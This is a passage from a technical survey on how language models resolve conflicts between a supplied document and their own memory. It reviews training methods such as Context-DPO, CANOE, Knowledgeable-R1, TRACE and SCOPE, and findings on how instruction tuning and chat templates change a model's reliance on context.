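The Moore question comes from ConFiQA, a benchmark that Bi and colleagues built for both training and testing. They collected 30,295 facts about well-known subjects from Wikidata, a public database. GPT-4 wrote descriptions containing these facts, and a program then replaced the answers, including their aliases and name variants, with false ones. ConFiQA has three sets of 6,000 questions. Questions in the first set need one fact, which is false in the text. Questions in the other two need a chain of two to four facts, one of which is false in the second set and all of which are false in the third.

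Context-DPO made models follow the text more often. On single-fact questions, the rate rose from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B and from 35.8% to 69.7% for Llama3-8B. Llama's true answers fell from 44.3% to 12.7%, and answers that matched neither the text nor the truth fell from about 20% to 18%, so the model had not simply switched to a third answer. The effect also carried over to Natural Questions passages altered by the 2021 swapping procedure, where the share of Llama's responses containing the substitute rose from 60.7% to 98.4%.

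ConFiQA's scoring may penalise careful models, because a response that gives the document's answer but also mentions the true one does not count as faithful. GPT-4o scored only 12.1% on single-fact questions, while the much weaker Llama2-7B scored 61.5%. Some of that difference may come from responses that pointed out the document's error, which many users would prefer.

Bi and colleagues also trained the models on the preferred answers alone, to see whether the rejected answers mattered. This barely helped, raising Qwen2-7B from 24.0% to 24.8%, and they concluded that supervised training is not enough. But their supervised baseline was probably unusually weak, because supervised training on altered passages worked well in the T5 experiments described earlier. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, also gained nearly as much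 from supervised training on their own data as from Context-DPO.

Their own method, CANOE, uses reinforcement learning. They took about 30,000 Wikidata facts and had GPT-4o write passages and questions around them, giving 10,000 training examples of four kinds:

- passages that state the true answer directly;
- passages that require reasoning over two to four facts;
- mixtures of up to three examples' passages in random order;
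- passages in which the answer is false.

The passage's answer is always the correct one for training. CANOE builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and each is judged against the rest. If an answer has reward R, its advantage is

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For example, if two of eight answers earn 1 and six earn 0, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

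CANOE trains a model to write some reasoning, then a long answer, then a short one, and adds up three rewards of 0 or 1. The first is for a short answer that matches the answer in the passage, and the second is for the correct layout. For the third, the program replaces the passage with the long answer and checks whether the model can still find the right short answer. Without the third reward, the trained model tended to copy fragments of the passage even when asked to write at length. It scored 23.5 for the quality of its long answers, compared with 64.3 before any training and 79.7 with the full method.

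The table compares the methods' accuracy, in percent, on Llama-3-8B. A response counts as correct if it contains the passage's answer, a looser rule than Bi and colleagues used.

| Training | ConFiQA, altered passages | The same kind of questions, true passages | FaithEval, altered passages with multiple-choice answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 59.3 | 52.0 |
| Supervised, on CANOE's data | 70.3 | 59.9 | 43.0 |
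| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 59.5 | 37.5 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 84.9 | 74.6 |

After Context-DPO, the model followed altered passages more often on ConFiQA but less often on FaithEval, where it had to choose from a list of options. Like the training on swapped names in the previous section, Context-DPO seems to have taught the model something narrower than a general rule to trust the passage.

CANOE improved all three scores, but conflicts with memory cannot explain most of the improvement. The untrained model did about as badly on true passages as on altered ones, and CANOE helped slightly more on the true ones. When Si and colleagues replaced the altered training passages with true ones, the model kept three-quarters of its gain in average accuracy on short answers. CANOE may have mostly taught the model to read a passage and state its answer clearly, which is useful for retrieval but differs from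 overriding memory.

Both groups checked that the models had not forgotten what they knew. Context-DPO changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by little more than two points in either direction. Si and colleagues tested CANOE on FaithEval's questions without the passages and found that training had not reduced accuracy. Because these tests supplied no document, they show that the models kept their knowledge, but not that the models would rely on it when a document was false. Neither method rewards a model for doing that, so good results from either show a preference for documents, not an ability to tell documents from memory.

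### Rewarding the true answer

The opposite goal is to answer correctly whether or not the document is correct. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call this situated faithfulness. They point out that a false document cannot help a model answer a question, so accuracy with false documents should not exceed closed-book accuracy. Llama-3-8B answered 69.7% of their TriviaQA questions correctly without a document, so if half the documents are false, its accuracy could be at most (100 + 69.7) / 2, or about 85%.

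The ceiling applies only if the model can recognise every false document, and it can often check a document only against its memory. The shop's 14-day page would look the same whether the shop had changed its policy or somebody had mistyped the number.

Ordinary GRPO struggles with false documents. If a model always repeats the document's answer, all its attempts are wrong and it has no success to learn from. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces a method called Knowledgeable-R1, which gets around this by bringing in answers written without the document:

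1. The model answers the question several times without the document. Each answer earns 1 if it is true and 0 if not.
2. The model answers several times with the document, under the same scoring.
3. The program takes the answers from the first step and calculates how likely the model would be to write them with the document in view.
4. Training makes the better answers more likely, comparing the remembered answers with those written from the document.

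Suppose the document is false, and the model answers correctly in two of three attempts without it and in none of three with it. Ordinary GRPO uses only the three failures, which provide no training signal because their rewards are all the same. Knowledgeable-R1 pools all six rewards, whose mean is 0.33. The two correct answers each have an advantage of 1.41, so the model becomes more likely to give them even when it is shown the false document.

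The full objective adds three terms with equal weight: accuracy without the document, accuracy with it, and the probability of the remembered answers when the document is present. A further adjustment reduces the penalty on wrong remembered answers. In one training run, this penalty fell to a hundredth of its normal size within eight steps, so from then on the third term mostly rewarded correct remembered answers and barely penalized wrong ones.

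Knowledgeable-R1 was trained on ConFiQA with equal numbers of true and false passages, and the target was always the true answer. The two methods therefore train models to respond to altered passages in opposite ways. On the Moore question, Context-DPO rewards the altered passage's answer, "Željko Komšić", while Knowledgeable-R1 rewards the true answer, "Charles III".

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, pursue the same goal with TRACE, a method that trains a model on debates between models. The model to be trained first answers without the document. It then proposes answers with the document, while a stronger model criticises them and a third model decides when to end the debate, which lasts at most five rounds. A program sorts the proposed answers into right and wrong, and labels each training record by whether memory, the document or both support the true answer.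 It discards questions where neither does. The models debate only to prepare the training data, so the finished model answers alone.

TRACE's training objective has four parts. In the table, p is the probability the model gives to a token, and a runs from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end.

| Part | Penalty for each token | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −log p | Makes the true answer more likely |
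| Wrong answer from the debate | −log(1 − p) | Makes that answer less likely |
| Later part of the correct answer | −(1 + ρa) log p | Gives later tokens more weight, by an amount that ρ sets |
| Stopping too early | −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of stopping | Discourages unfinished answers |

The second part works like the rejected answer in DPO. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3, and at a probability of 0.1 it is 0.11. The last two parts correct a side effect of this kind of training, in which models gave fragments such as "Consor" for "Consort of the United Kingdom". The memory and document labels only set the weight of each record, and TRACE doesn't train the model to report which source it used.

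The next table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that exactly match the true answer. For the multi-step questions with false passages, each passage contains one false fact.

| Method | One-step, true passage | One-step, false passage | Multi-step, true passage | Multi-step, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document, untrained | 31.67 | 32.31 | 27.72 | 25.93 |
| Document, untrained | 74.35 | 11.31 | 65.68 | 13.47 |
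| Supervised training | 74.70 | 21.97 | 71.95 | 24.92 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 80.03 | 26.01 | 77.56 | 26.94 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 80.90 | 29.40 | 75.08 | 43.94 |
| TRACE | 86.91 | 37.48 | 90.92 | 47.64 |

Both methods outperform an untrained model with either kind of passage, but the last column cannot measure only reliance on memory. Knowledgeable-R1 scores 43.94% with false passages, well above the original model's closed-book accuracy of 25.93%, which would be the ceiling if it relied only on what the original model remembered. Part of the gap arises because training taught the model new answers, raising its closed-book accuracy on these questions to 36.70%. The remaining seven points probably come from the passages, which are false in only one fact and can still contain clues to the true answer, as in the T5 experiment.

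A fairer measure uses only questions that the original model could answer without a document. When given a false passage, the original model still gave the true answer on 32.47% of the multi-step questions. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 57.61% and Knowledgeable-R1 to 89.61%. On one-step questions the figures were 28.50%, 62.50% and 66.00%, so Knowledgeable-R1's special treatment of memory added little to ordinary GRPO there.

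On questions in a multi-step set where the model's original memory was wrong and the passage was right, Knowledgeable-R1 gave the true answer 69.06% of the time, slightly less often than ordinary GRPO at 72.20%. This is evidence that the trained model chooses between sources and has not simply learned to ignore passages. Neither Context-DPO nor CANOE can provide such evidence.

How the model chooses is less clear. Like the T5 model, it may have learned to notice that a passage has been edited. Its accuracy also seems to depend heavily on practice with false passages. When half the training passages were false, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 43.94% on false test passages. When one in a hundred was false, it scored 17.34%, against 14.31% for ordinary GRPO and 13.47% with no training. The researchers see this as proof of a genuine decision rule, but a three-point gain over GRPO is weak evidence.

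TRACE's lead over Knowledgeable-R1 is also hard to interpret. Its figures for the earlier methods match the 2025 paper's to the second decimal place, so the researchers probably copied them instead of rerunning those methods. On multi-step questions, TRACE leads by almost 16 points with true passages but by less than four with false ones, which suggests that much of the lead comes from better reading or better-formed answers. Exact matching gives no credit for unfinished answers such as "Consor", and removing the two parts of TRACE that discourage them lowered its average score from 65.51% to 61.37%. Removing the debate lowered it less, to 62.75%. On Llama3.1-8B, Knowledgeable-R1 still scored higher on multi-step questions with one false fact, at 55.39% against TRACE's 50.17%.

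### What resistance costs

A model that learns to reject more false documents may also reject some true ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues measured both effects on Llama-3-8B. Their training method, CR-DPO, teaches the model to reason about which source to trust. For each question, they told the model the right answer and asked it to argue for that answer, then told it that a wrong answer was right and asked it to argue for that one. The argument for the right answer became the preferred response in a DPO pair, and the argument for the wrong answer became the rejected response.

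In one test, the question was which city Richard Daley governed as mayor for 21 years, and the document's answer was Philadelphia. Before training, the model recalled that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976 but still accepted Philadelphia because the document was so detailed. After training, it used the same dates to reject the document.

The table shows percent accuracy, first with true documents and then with false ones. With the plain prompt, the model was told to use the document, and with the reasoning prompt, it was told to weigh the document against its own answer. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of true documents above which the untrained model with the plain prompt is more accurate than the trained model.

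| Questions | Closed-book | Plain prompt | Reasoning prompt | Reasoning prompt after CR-DPO | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 69.7 | 96.0 / 12.0 | 86.7 / 34.0 | 85.3 / 61.0 | 82% |
| PopQA, some on obscure subjects | 43.0 | 98.3 / 14.3 | 82.7 / 33.7 | 89.3 / 42.7 | 76% |
| Natural Questions | 42.7 | 87.3 / 12.0 | 76.3 / 23.0 | 76.3 / 36.0 | 69% |
| FreshQA, some on changing facts | 32.7 | 91.3 / 2.7 | 66.0 / 19.0 | 70.0 / 29.3 | 56% |
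| ClashEval | 19.3 | 88.0 / 10.7 | 79.0 / 11.3 | 86.3 / 13.3 | 60% |
| RedditQA, errors from real posts | 76.7 | 89.8 / 9.7 | 86.4 / 43.8 | 87.5 / 71.6 | 96% |

On TriviaQA, the trained model gains 49 points of accuracy when the document is false and loses 10.7 when it is true, so it is more accurate overall unless more than 82% of the documents are true. A shop with well-kept pages would exceed that figure and do better with the untrained model. The loss on true documents was largest on FreshQA, at 21 points. Accuracy with true documents is important there because a document about a changing fact is often newer than the model's memory.

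Most of this loss came from the prompt. Asking the untrained model to weigh the sources lowered its accuracy with true documents on all six sets. With the same prompt, training raised accuracy with false documents on all six sets and with true documents on four. It lowered accuracy with true documents only on TriviaQA, by 1.4 points. So training improved the model's choice between document and memory, and didn't just make it reject documents more often. On PopQA, the trained model almost reached the closed-book ceiling.

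A simple rule that required no training also did well. It used the model's closed-book answer if the model was confident enough in it, and the document's answer otherwise. Averaged over the six sets, with true and false documents weighted equally, the rule scored 58.7%, compared with 51.0% for the plain prompt and 62.4% for CR-DPO.

Knowledgeable-R1 measured the same trade-off by changing the weights in its objective. On multi-step questions where every fact in the false passages was wrong, doubling the weight on answers written from the document raised accuracy with true passages from 75.51% to 78.04% and lowered accuracy with false ones from 37.34% to 32.73%. Ordinary GRPO scored 77.36% with true passages and 19.74% with false ones, so the reweighted version was better with both. A developer starting from ordinary GRPO can therefore gain some resistance to false passages with no measured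 loss of accuracy on true ones, but gaining more resistance means giving up some of that accuracy.

*KnowPO* (2024), an earlier DPO method, tried to balance following documents with ignoring irrelevant ones by using separate preference data for each. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of unbalanced training data. Their benchmark presents each of 1,000 questions in four forms: alone, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. The hints imitate sources such as forum replies, answer keys and retrieved documents.

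Their method, SCOPE, starts from questions that a model answers correctly without a hint but gets wrong after a misleading one. It pairs the right answer with the wrong one and trains on that pair equally often in all four forms. The researchers compared SCOPE with DPO on the misleading form alone, and with supervised training on the right answers in all four forms. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, as percentages correct.

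| Training or prompt | No hint | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 |
| Warning in the prompt, no training | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Supervised, all four forms | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 |
| DPO, misleading hints only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

The model trained with DPO on misleading hints alone gained nine points on those hints and lost 22 on correct ones. It then did worse with a correct hint than with none, so it had learned to go against hints, not just ignore them. SCOPE gained as much resistance to misleading hints without that loss. Qwen3-4B, the other model trained, lost only 2.7 points on correct hints after DPO on misleading hints alone, so the loss varies a lot between models.

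This experiment also tests what rejected answers add better than the Context-DPO study does, because the supervised model saw the same prompts and right answers as SCOPE. Supervised training and SCOPE gave similar resistance to misleading hints, but supervised training lost five points on correct hints, while SCOPE gained 1.5. In this experiment, the rejected answers mainly helped the model keep using correct hints.

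SCOPE's training examples never require a hint, however. The model could already answer every question alone, and the preferred answer is the same in all four forms. The trained model still gains eight points from correct hints, compared with nine before training, but SCOPE preserved this ability rather than teaching it. Many of the questions are also mathematics or reasoning problems, where a model can check a hint by working out the answer, which it can't do for a fact such as a shop's return period.

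A warning in the prompt provided most of the resistance to misleading hints that SCOPE did. It raised accuracy on those hints by 7.6 points on Llama, compared with 8.7 for SCOPE, and by 17.7 points on Qwen, compared with 18.2. It lowered accuracy on correct hints by 1.3 points on Llama and 1.6 on Qwen. Misleading hints also affected larger models that had no special training or warning, lowering accuracy from 96.0% to 86.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 96.0% to 84.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

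None of these rewards suits a shop that wants only documented answers, because they don't account for declining to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward that accounts for it. Each question comes with one text with enough information to answer it and one without. With the sufficient text, a correct answer earns the most, and even a wrong answer earns more than declining. With the insufficient text, the model is rewarded for declining and penalized for answering. An assistant that has only the page about delivery charges would therefore lose points for answering "30 days", even if 30 days is right.

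## How ordinary instruction tuning changes reliance on the document

Most models never get training designed to settle conflicts between document and memory, but they do get instruction tuning, the general training on requests and good responses that turns a raw model into an assistant. Goyal and colleagues measured context reliance throughout instruction tuning and found that it rose at first and then fell, a pattern they call context-parametric inversion. The fall is unexpected because many of the training requests come with a text to summarise or answer from.

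### A rise and then a fall

The researchers trained three models (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on three public instruction sets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two passes through the data. Every 50 steps, they ran the biography and quotation tests described earlier and a third test on world facts. The score is the share of responses that contain the answer given in the input.

| Test | Example | Answer from the input | Answer from memory |
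|---|---|---|---|
| World facts, 400 questions | A passage says that Afghanistan moved its capital after an earthquake in 2030 | Herat | Kabul |
| Biographies | A life of Leonardo da Vinci gives his name as Enrico Fermi, and the question is who made the *Mona Lisa* | Enrico Fermi | Leonardo da Vinci |
| Quotations | An instruction asks for a quote beginning "Actions speak louder than" and ending in "thoughts" | thoughts | words |

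ChatGPT wrote the passages for the world-facts test. The researchers had it vary where the answer appeared, because earlier generated passages usually gave the answer at the start, which made the test too easy.

During training on TULU, Llama2-7B's context reliance rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. On the world facts test, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining, and on the quotations test it rose from 40% to 70%. Meanwhile, the model's average score on four standard benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving. The reading benchmark was SQuAD, on which a model can do well by reading or by remembering. A developer who watched only these benchmarks would miss the fall in context reliance.

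Several simple explanations do not account for the fall in reliance on the document. Repeated examples were not the cause on quotations, where reliance peaked well before the model finished its first pass through the data. Reliance also fell whether the researchers updated all the weights or used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. Telling the model to answer only from the supplied context did not prevent the fall either.

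Although reliance fell from its peak, Llama2-7B still followed the context slightly more often at the end of training than the raw model had. Some of the decline may be reasonable. The passage about Enrico Fermi still says that he was born in Vinci in 1452 and painted *The Last Supper*, so a model that answers "Leonardo da Vinci" may have recognised a garbled biography. This doesn't justify the decline on the quotations, where the instruction states exactly which word to use.

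### Which training examples cause the fall

Goyal and colleagues then removed different kinds of examples from the training data to see which ones were responsible, mostly using Llama2-7B and Alpaca.

The researchers first considered whether the model was memorising facts from the instruction data that contradicted the test passages. They removed the examples in Alpaca that mention countries or their capitals, about 5% of the total, and tested the model on passages with false capitals, such as one that makes Lyon the capital of France. The model's reliance on the passages still rose and fell, so the training had changed how it treats facts that the instruction data did not cover.

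Training only on examples that came with a text produced the same fall, so a shortage of such examples is probably not the cause. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include a text, and most of the rest ask the model to answer from memory. The fall appeared after training on that 30% alone and after training on SQuAD. This is the most surprising result, because training only on correct reading comprehension eventually made the model less likely to follow a false passage.

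The remaining question was whether each example needed its text. Goyal and colleagues call an example context-critical if the model needs the text for the whole response and could not use memory instead. Ranking a team's players from a table of scores is context-critical, but saying which country Lionel Messi plays for is not, even with an overview of his career attached, because the model can answer from memory.

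Some examples need their text for only part of the response. Suppose the text names a country and the user asks for that country's five top scorers. During training, the model predicts each token of the response given the correct earlier tokens. The first player's name reveals the country, so the model can predict the other four names without the text. The researchers count this example as non-context-critical too.

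To measure the difference, they calculated the perplexity of each target response with its text removed. If the response has n tokens and the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ ).

A response has a perplexity of 2 if each of its tokens has a probability of 0.5, and 100 if each has a probability of 0.01. High perplexity without the text means the model needed the text. A shop's return period would usually be context-critical by this measure, but less so if it is the common 30 days.

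The researchers removed the 25% of examples with the lowest perplexity. Reliance then barely fell on Alpaca, and it did not fall in the same experiment on SQuAD. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to be the reason, since reliance had still fallen when they kept only the examples with a text, which removed 70% of Alpaca. But low perplexity also picks out short and formulaic responses, so the filter may have removed something else that matters. The model also scored lower on the standard benchmarks than after training on all of Alpaca, and the filter is hard to apply to instruction sets that don't separate the text from the request.

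### Why the fall comes late

If examples that don't need their text cause the fall, it is odd that they do no harm at first. Goyal and colleagues explain the delay with a proof about a very small transformer, with one layer and one attention head. Attention sets how much each input token contributes to the next prediction.

Each input has three tokens: a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The correct answer is always the context token. When the relation token itself gets no attention, as the proof assumes at the start, the network's scores for the possible answers are

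z = a_c · v(c) + a_s · v(s),

where a_c and a_s are the shares of attention on the context and the subject, and v(c) and v(s) are the scores that each of them contributes. Training changes only the query and key weights, which determine the attention. The value weights, which help determine v(c) and v(s), stay fixed.

In a context-critical example, the subject favours no particular answer. In a non-context-critical one, the network memorised the fact in pretraining, so the subject supports the right answer even more strongly than the context does. Leaving out a constant, one example pushes attention towards the context by

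a_c · a_s · (1 − p) · g.

Here p is the probability that the network gives the right answer, and g is the context's score for that answer minus the subject's score. Training on an example shifts attention towards the context if g is positive, as in context-critical examples, and towards the subject if g is negative, as in non-context-critical ones. The factor 1 − p makes this shift small when the network is already likely to answer correctly.

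An example with invented numbers illustrates how the balance can change. The context adds 4 to the right answer's score whether the fact is known or unknown. The subject adds 12 if the fact is known and 0 if it is unknown. There are 100 wrong answers, each with a score of 0.

| Attention on the context | p, unknown fact | Push | p, known fact | Push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | +0.93 | 0.97 | −0.06 | +0.87 |
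| 0.9 | 0.27 | +0.26 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.06 |

At the start, attention is split evenly between the subject and the context. The network already answers the known fact correctly from the subject, so that example has little effect, and training on the unknown fact shifts attention towards the context. This improves the answer to the unknown fact but worsens the answer to the known one, which depends on attention to the subject. By the time the context has 90% of the attention, the known fact has the larger effect, and attention moves back towards the subject.

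The same shift affects cases where the context contradicts what the model remembers. If the input is "Chiang Mai", "Thailand" and "capital", the context supports Chiang Mai, while the subject, Thailand, supports the remembered answer, Bangkok. The proof shows that the probability of the context's answer relative to the remembered one rises after the first training step and falls after the second.

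Two further results suggest why ordinary instruction data might make the problem worse. Adding examples of pure recall, with a subject and a relation but no context, increases the pull towards the subject. If the value weights are trained too, the network starts to memorise the facts in the context-critical examples. It then relies less and less on the context to answer them, so a dataset that begins as mostly context-critical may not stay that way.

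The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- each subject has one answer, and each pair of subject and answer appears only once in the data;
- all subjects share one direction in the network's internal space and all contexts share another, with the remaining parts of their representations unrelated;
- attention is split equally between context and subject at the start;
- wrong answers get symmetrical scores;
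- there are at least as many context-critical examples as non-context-critical ones.

The proof also covers only two training steps, and it shows that attention reverses at some learning rate, which may have to be large. In the invented example, small steps would bring attention on the context to about 0.86, where the two pushes cancel, and leave it there. Attention falls only if a step overshoots that point. Real training takes many small steps, and the network has many layers, so the proof shows that a mixture of examples can make attention rise and then fall, but not that this is what happened in Llama2-7B.

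Attention measurements from the real model provide some indirect support. During training on Alpaca, Llama2-7B's attention to the context, averaged over all layers, rose and then fell. Goyal and colleagues do not draw a causal conclusion from this, because later tokens in a deep network can already carry information from the context. By attending to those tokens, the model may still be using the context indirectly.

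The theory also suggested a remedy. If training the value weights lets the model store more facts, training only the query and key weights might preserve the model's reliance on the context. This helped on world facts but not on the biographies or quotations, and it could lower the benchmark scores. Adding altered documents, the other remedy tested, helped only on conflicts similar to the added examples.

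### What the chat template does

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found a related loss in a simpler task where nothing contradicts the model's memory. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, hiding a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, unrelated text and asking the model to retrieve it. They compared the raw and official instruction-tuned versions of eight open models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. Each score is the average share of the sentence's keywords that the model reproduced across 400 tests, one for each combination of 20 text lengths and 20 positions for the sentence.

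Six of the eight models did worse after instruction tuning. Most lost a few percentage points, but one fell from 100% to 84.7%. The cause was largely the chat template, the markers that show a tuned model which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. When the researchers removed the markers, all eight tuned models improved, and the model with the largest loss recovered to 99.3%. Instruction tuning therefore left the models' ability to find the sentence mostly intact, but they used it less well in the format that chat products use.

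Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learn to treat the user and assistant roles differently. With the template, the models paid less attention to the user's text and more to the assistant's, as measured in the single attention head that attended most to the user's text. When the researchers artificially increased attention to the user's text in Llama-2-13B-Chat, its score rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, about halfway to the 95.8% it reached without the template. But its score on questions that required arithmetic with facts from a passage fell slightly, from 46.2% to 45.8%. So attention probably explains part of the loss, but correcting it by hand isn't a good solution.

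Like Goyal and colleagues, they blame training examples that the model can answer without the user's text, but they identify these examples by attention instead of perplexity. For each token in a response, they add up the attention to the user's messages, using the head in a middle layer that attends to them most. They average this over the response and call the example context-dependent if the result is above 0.6. By this measure, 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM were context-dependent. The measure is rough because the user's messages include the question as well as any document, so attention to the question also counts.

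Wang and colleagues kept the other examples and added a special token to the context-dependent ones during training. Users can then add the token to a request when they want the model to rely on the supplied text. The table shows results for two of the three models they trained, first with ordinary instruction tuning and then with the token. The needle and SQuAD scores are percentages, and MT-Bench is a test of general helpfulness that GPT-4 scores out of ten.

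| Training data and model | Needle | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, Llama-2-7B | 33.8 → 70.1 | 76.8 → 79.1 | 6.5 → 5.7 |
| ShareGPT, Llama-3-8B | 89.6 → 94.0 | 83.1 → 84.8 | 7.4 → 7.2 |
| UltraChat, Llama-2-7B | 98.5 → 97.3 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 5.7 → 5.8 |
| UltraChat, Llama-3-8B | 100 → 100 | 85.1 → 86.3 | 7.2 → 6.9 |
| WizardLM, Llama-2-7B | 73.8 → 92.5 | 82.9 → 83.1 | 5.8 → 6.2 |
| WizardLM, Llama-3-8B | 98.5 → 98.7 | 88.3 → 88.5 | 7.1 → 7.5 |

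The token helped most where ordinary tuning had left the model poor at finding the sentence. On SQuAD it helped in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but by at most three points. General helpfulness fell in three of the nine. The researchers note that the token may also teach the model the style of the examples it marks, especially when there are few of them. ShareGPT had the smallest share of marked examples and the largest drop in helpfulness.

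A shop could use this method easily, because its software could add the token automatically whenever it supplies a page. The tests show that the token helps a model find information in a text, which would help it read the 14-day page. But none of them involves a knowledge conflict, so they don't show that the model would answer "14 days" when it remembers 30.

### Checks on newer models

Researchers have partly checked both effects on newer models. They have mostly compared base models with their finished versions, which would miss a rise and fall in reliance on the document in between.

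*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Gemma-3-4B, from 2025, and two slightly older small models. It presented each false fact either as a single sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or as a short passage with added invented details, in this example about Messi's career. The table shows how often the models followed the false fact, in percent.

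| Model | One sentence, raw model | One sentence, tuned model | Passage, raw model | Passage, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Instruction tuning made the models much less likely to accept a bare false claim, but it had little effect when the claim came in a coherent passage. Search systems usually return passages, so the passage columns are more relevant to retrieval. In those columns, the raw models already followed passages almost every time, whereas Llama2-7B began at 40% on the world-facts test. Newer models may therefore have less to gain early in training.

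A larger comparison supports the result for short claims. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with 65,778 false statements in different styles, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France." Tuned models generally accepted fewer of these statements than raw models did, although Qwen3-8B was an exception. The statements resemble a user's mistaken remarks more than retrieved documents, and developers often want models to reject them.

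*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) comes closest to repeating the original experiment. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on the instruction data for OLMo 2, an open model, and tested it during training, partly on the conflict questions from Goyal and colleagues. It gave the context's answer around 80% to 90% of the time throughout. This is evidence that inversion doesn't happen in every model, but it comes from one small model. The researchers also saved the model only every 1,000 steps, so they could have missed a brief early peak.

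They did find a change in which texts the model followed. As instruction tuning went on, it increasingly favoured texts that were short, fluent and worded like the question. The same change appeared in three other models, with up to 8 billion parameters. An average score can hide this, because a model may become more reliable on a clearly written page and less reliable on an awkwardly written one. Later preference training undid the change in Llama-3.2-1B but strengthened parts of it in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on different preference data.

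Further training on true passages doesn't always reduce context reliance. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained the tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on examples without conflicts. The model followed false contexts 55.8% of the time before this training and 58.3% after, a difference small enough to be chance. Goyal and colleagues found that reliance fell after training on SQuAD, but they started with a base model and used a much larger dataset. Gupta and Gupta made two passes over 1,500 examples, which may have been too little training for a fall to appear.

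*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct counterexample to the needle-in-a-haystack result. It studied models that replace most of their ordinary attention layers with ones that need less computation. Training the 9-billion-parameter HypeNet on Tulu-3, a newer instruction dataset, raised its score on the hardest version of the test from 52.0% to 86.8% at a length of 256,000 tokens. Training the same raw model on worked solutions to mathematics problems lowered the score to 22.8%. So the kind of instruction data matters a great deal, at least in these unusual models.

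Zhou and colleagues undid part of the damage by resetting the query and key weights to their values from before the mathematics training, which raised the score to 42.6%. Goyal and colleagues had instead trained only the query and key weights. The two remedies are compatible because Goyal and colleagues wanted to stop the model from storing more facts, while Zhou and colleagues wanted to restore its ability to find a distant sentence.

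Finished models from 2025 and later seem to follow a single document most of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed the supplied context in at least 94% of cases, however well they knew the true fact. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, followed it 94.7% of the time on facts it knew poorly and 72.0% on facts it knew well. These figures don't show whether reliance was higher earlier in training, and outside researchers can't check this for the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the base models.

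## What is lost when models are trained with supporting documents

Training a model on questions it can answer from memory seems to make it rely less on documents. One remedy is to include a useful document in every training example. Models trained this way use documents better, but they usually become worse at answering without a document, and some become much easier to mislead with a false one.

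### The same answers with and without a document

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) introduced a simple version of this training, and *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis. Each training example consists of an instruction, a relevant document and a response. One instruction asks for a fact about recycling. Its document is a passage about recycling in the European Union, and the response states that Europe recycled 3.67 million tonnes of plastic waste in 2018. The document goes directly before the response, and the loss is

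L = −Σ log P( rₖ | i, c, r₁, …, rₖ₋₁ ),

where i is the instruction, c is the document and rₖ is the k-th token of the response. The sum covers only the response, so the model never practises predicting the document. Ordinary instruction tuning uses the same formula without c. A model trained that way can predict "3.67 million" only if it has learned the figure, whereas a model that sees the document can copy it.

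The researchers trained two versions of each of three base models on the same 29,000 instructions and responses, adding documents for only one version. They tested both versions on 11 question sets, supplying a relevant document each time. In one set, Natural Questions with altered passages, the passage's answer counts as correct. The table shows percentages for the version trained without documents, then for the version trained with them.

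| Base model | Average of 11 sets | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.9 → 59.2 | 54.1 → 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7 → 61.5 | 60.7 → 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 → 66.5 | 58.2 → 71.0 |

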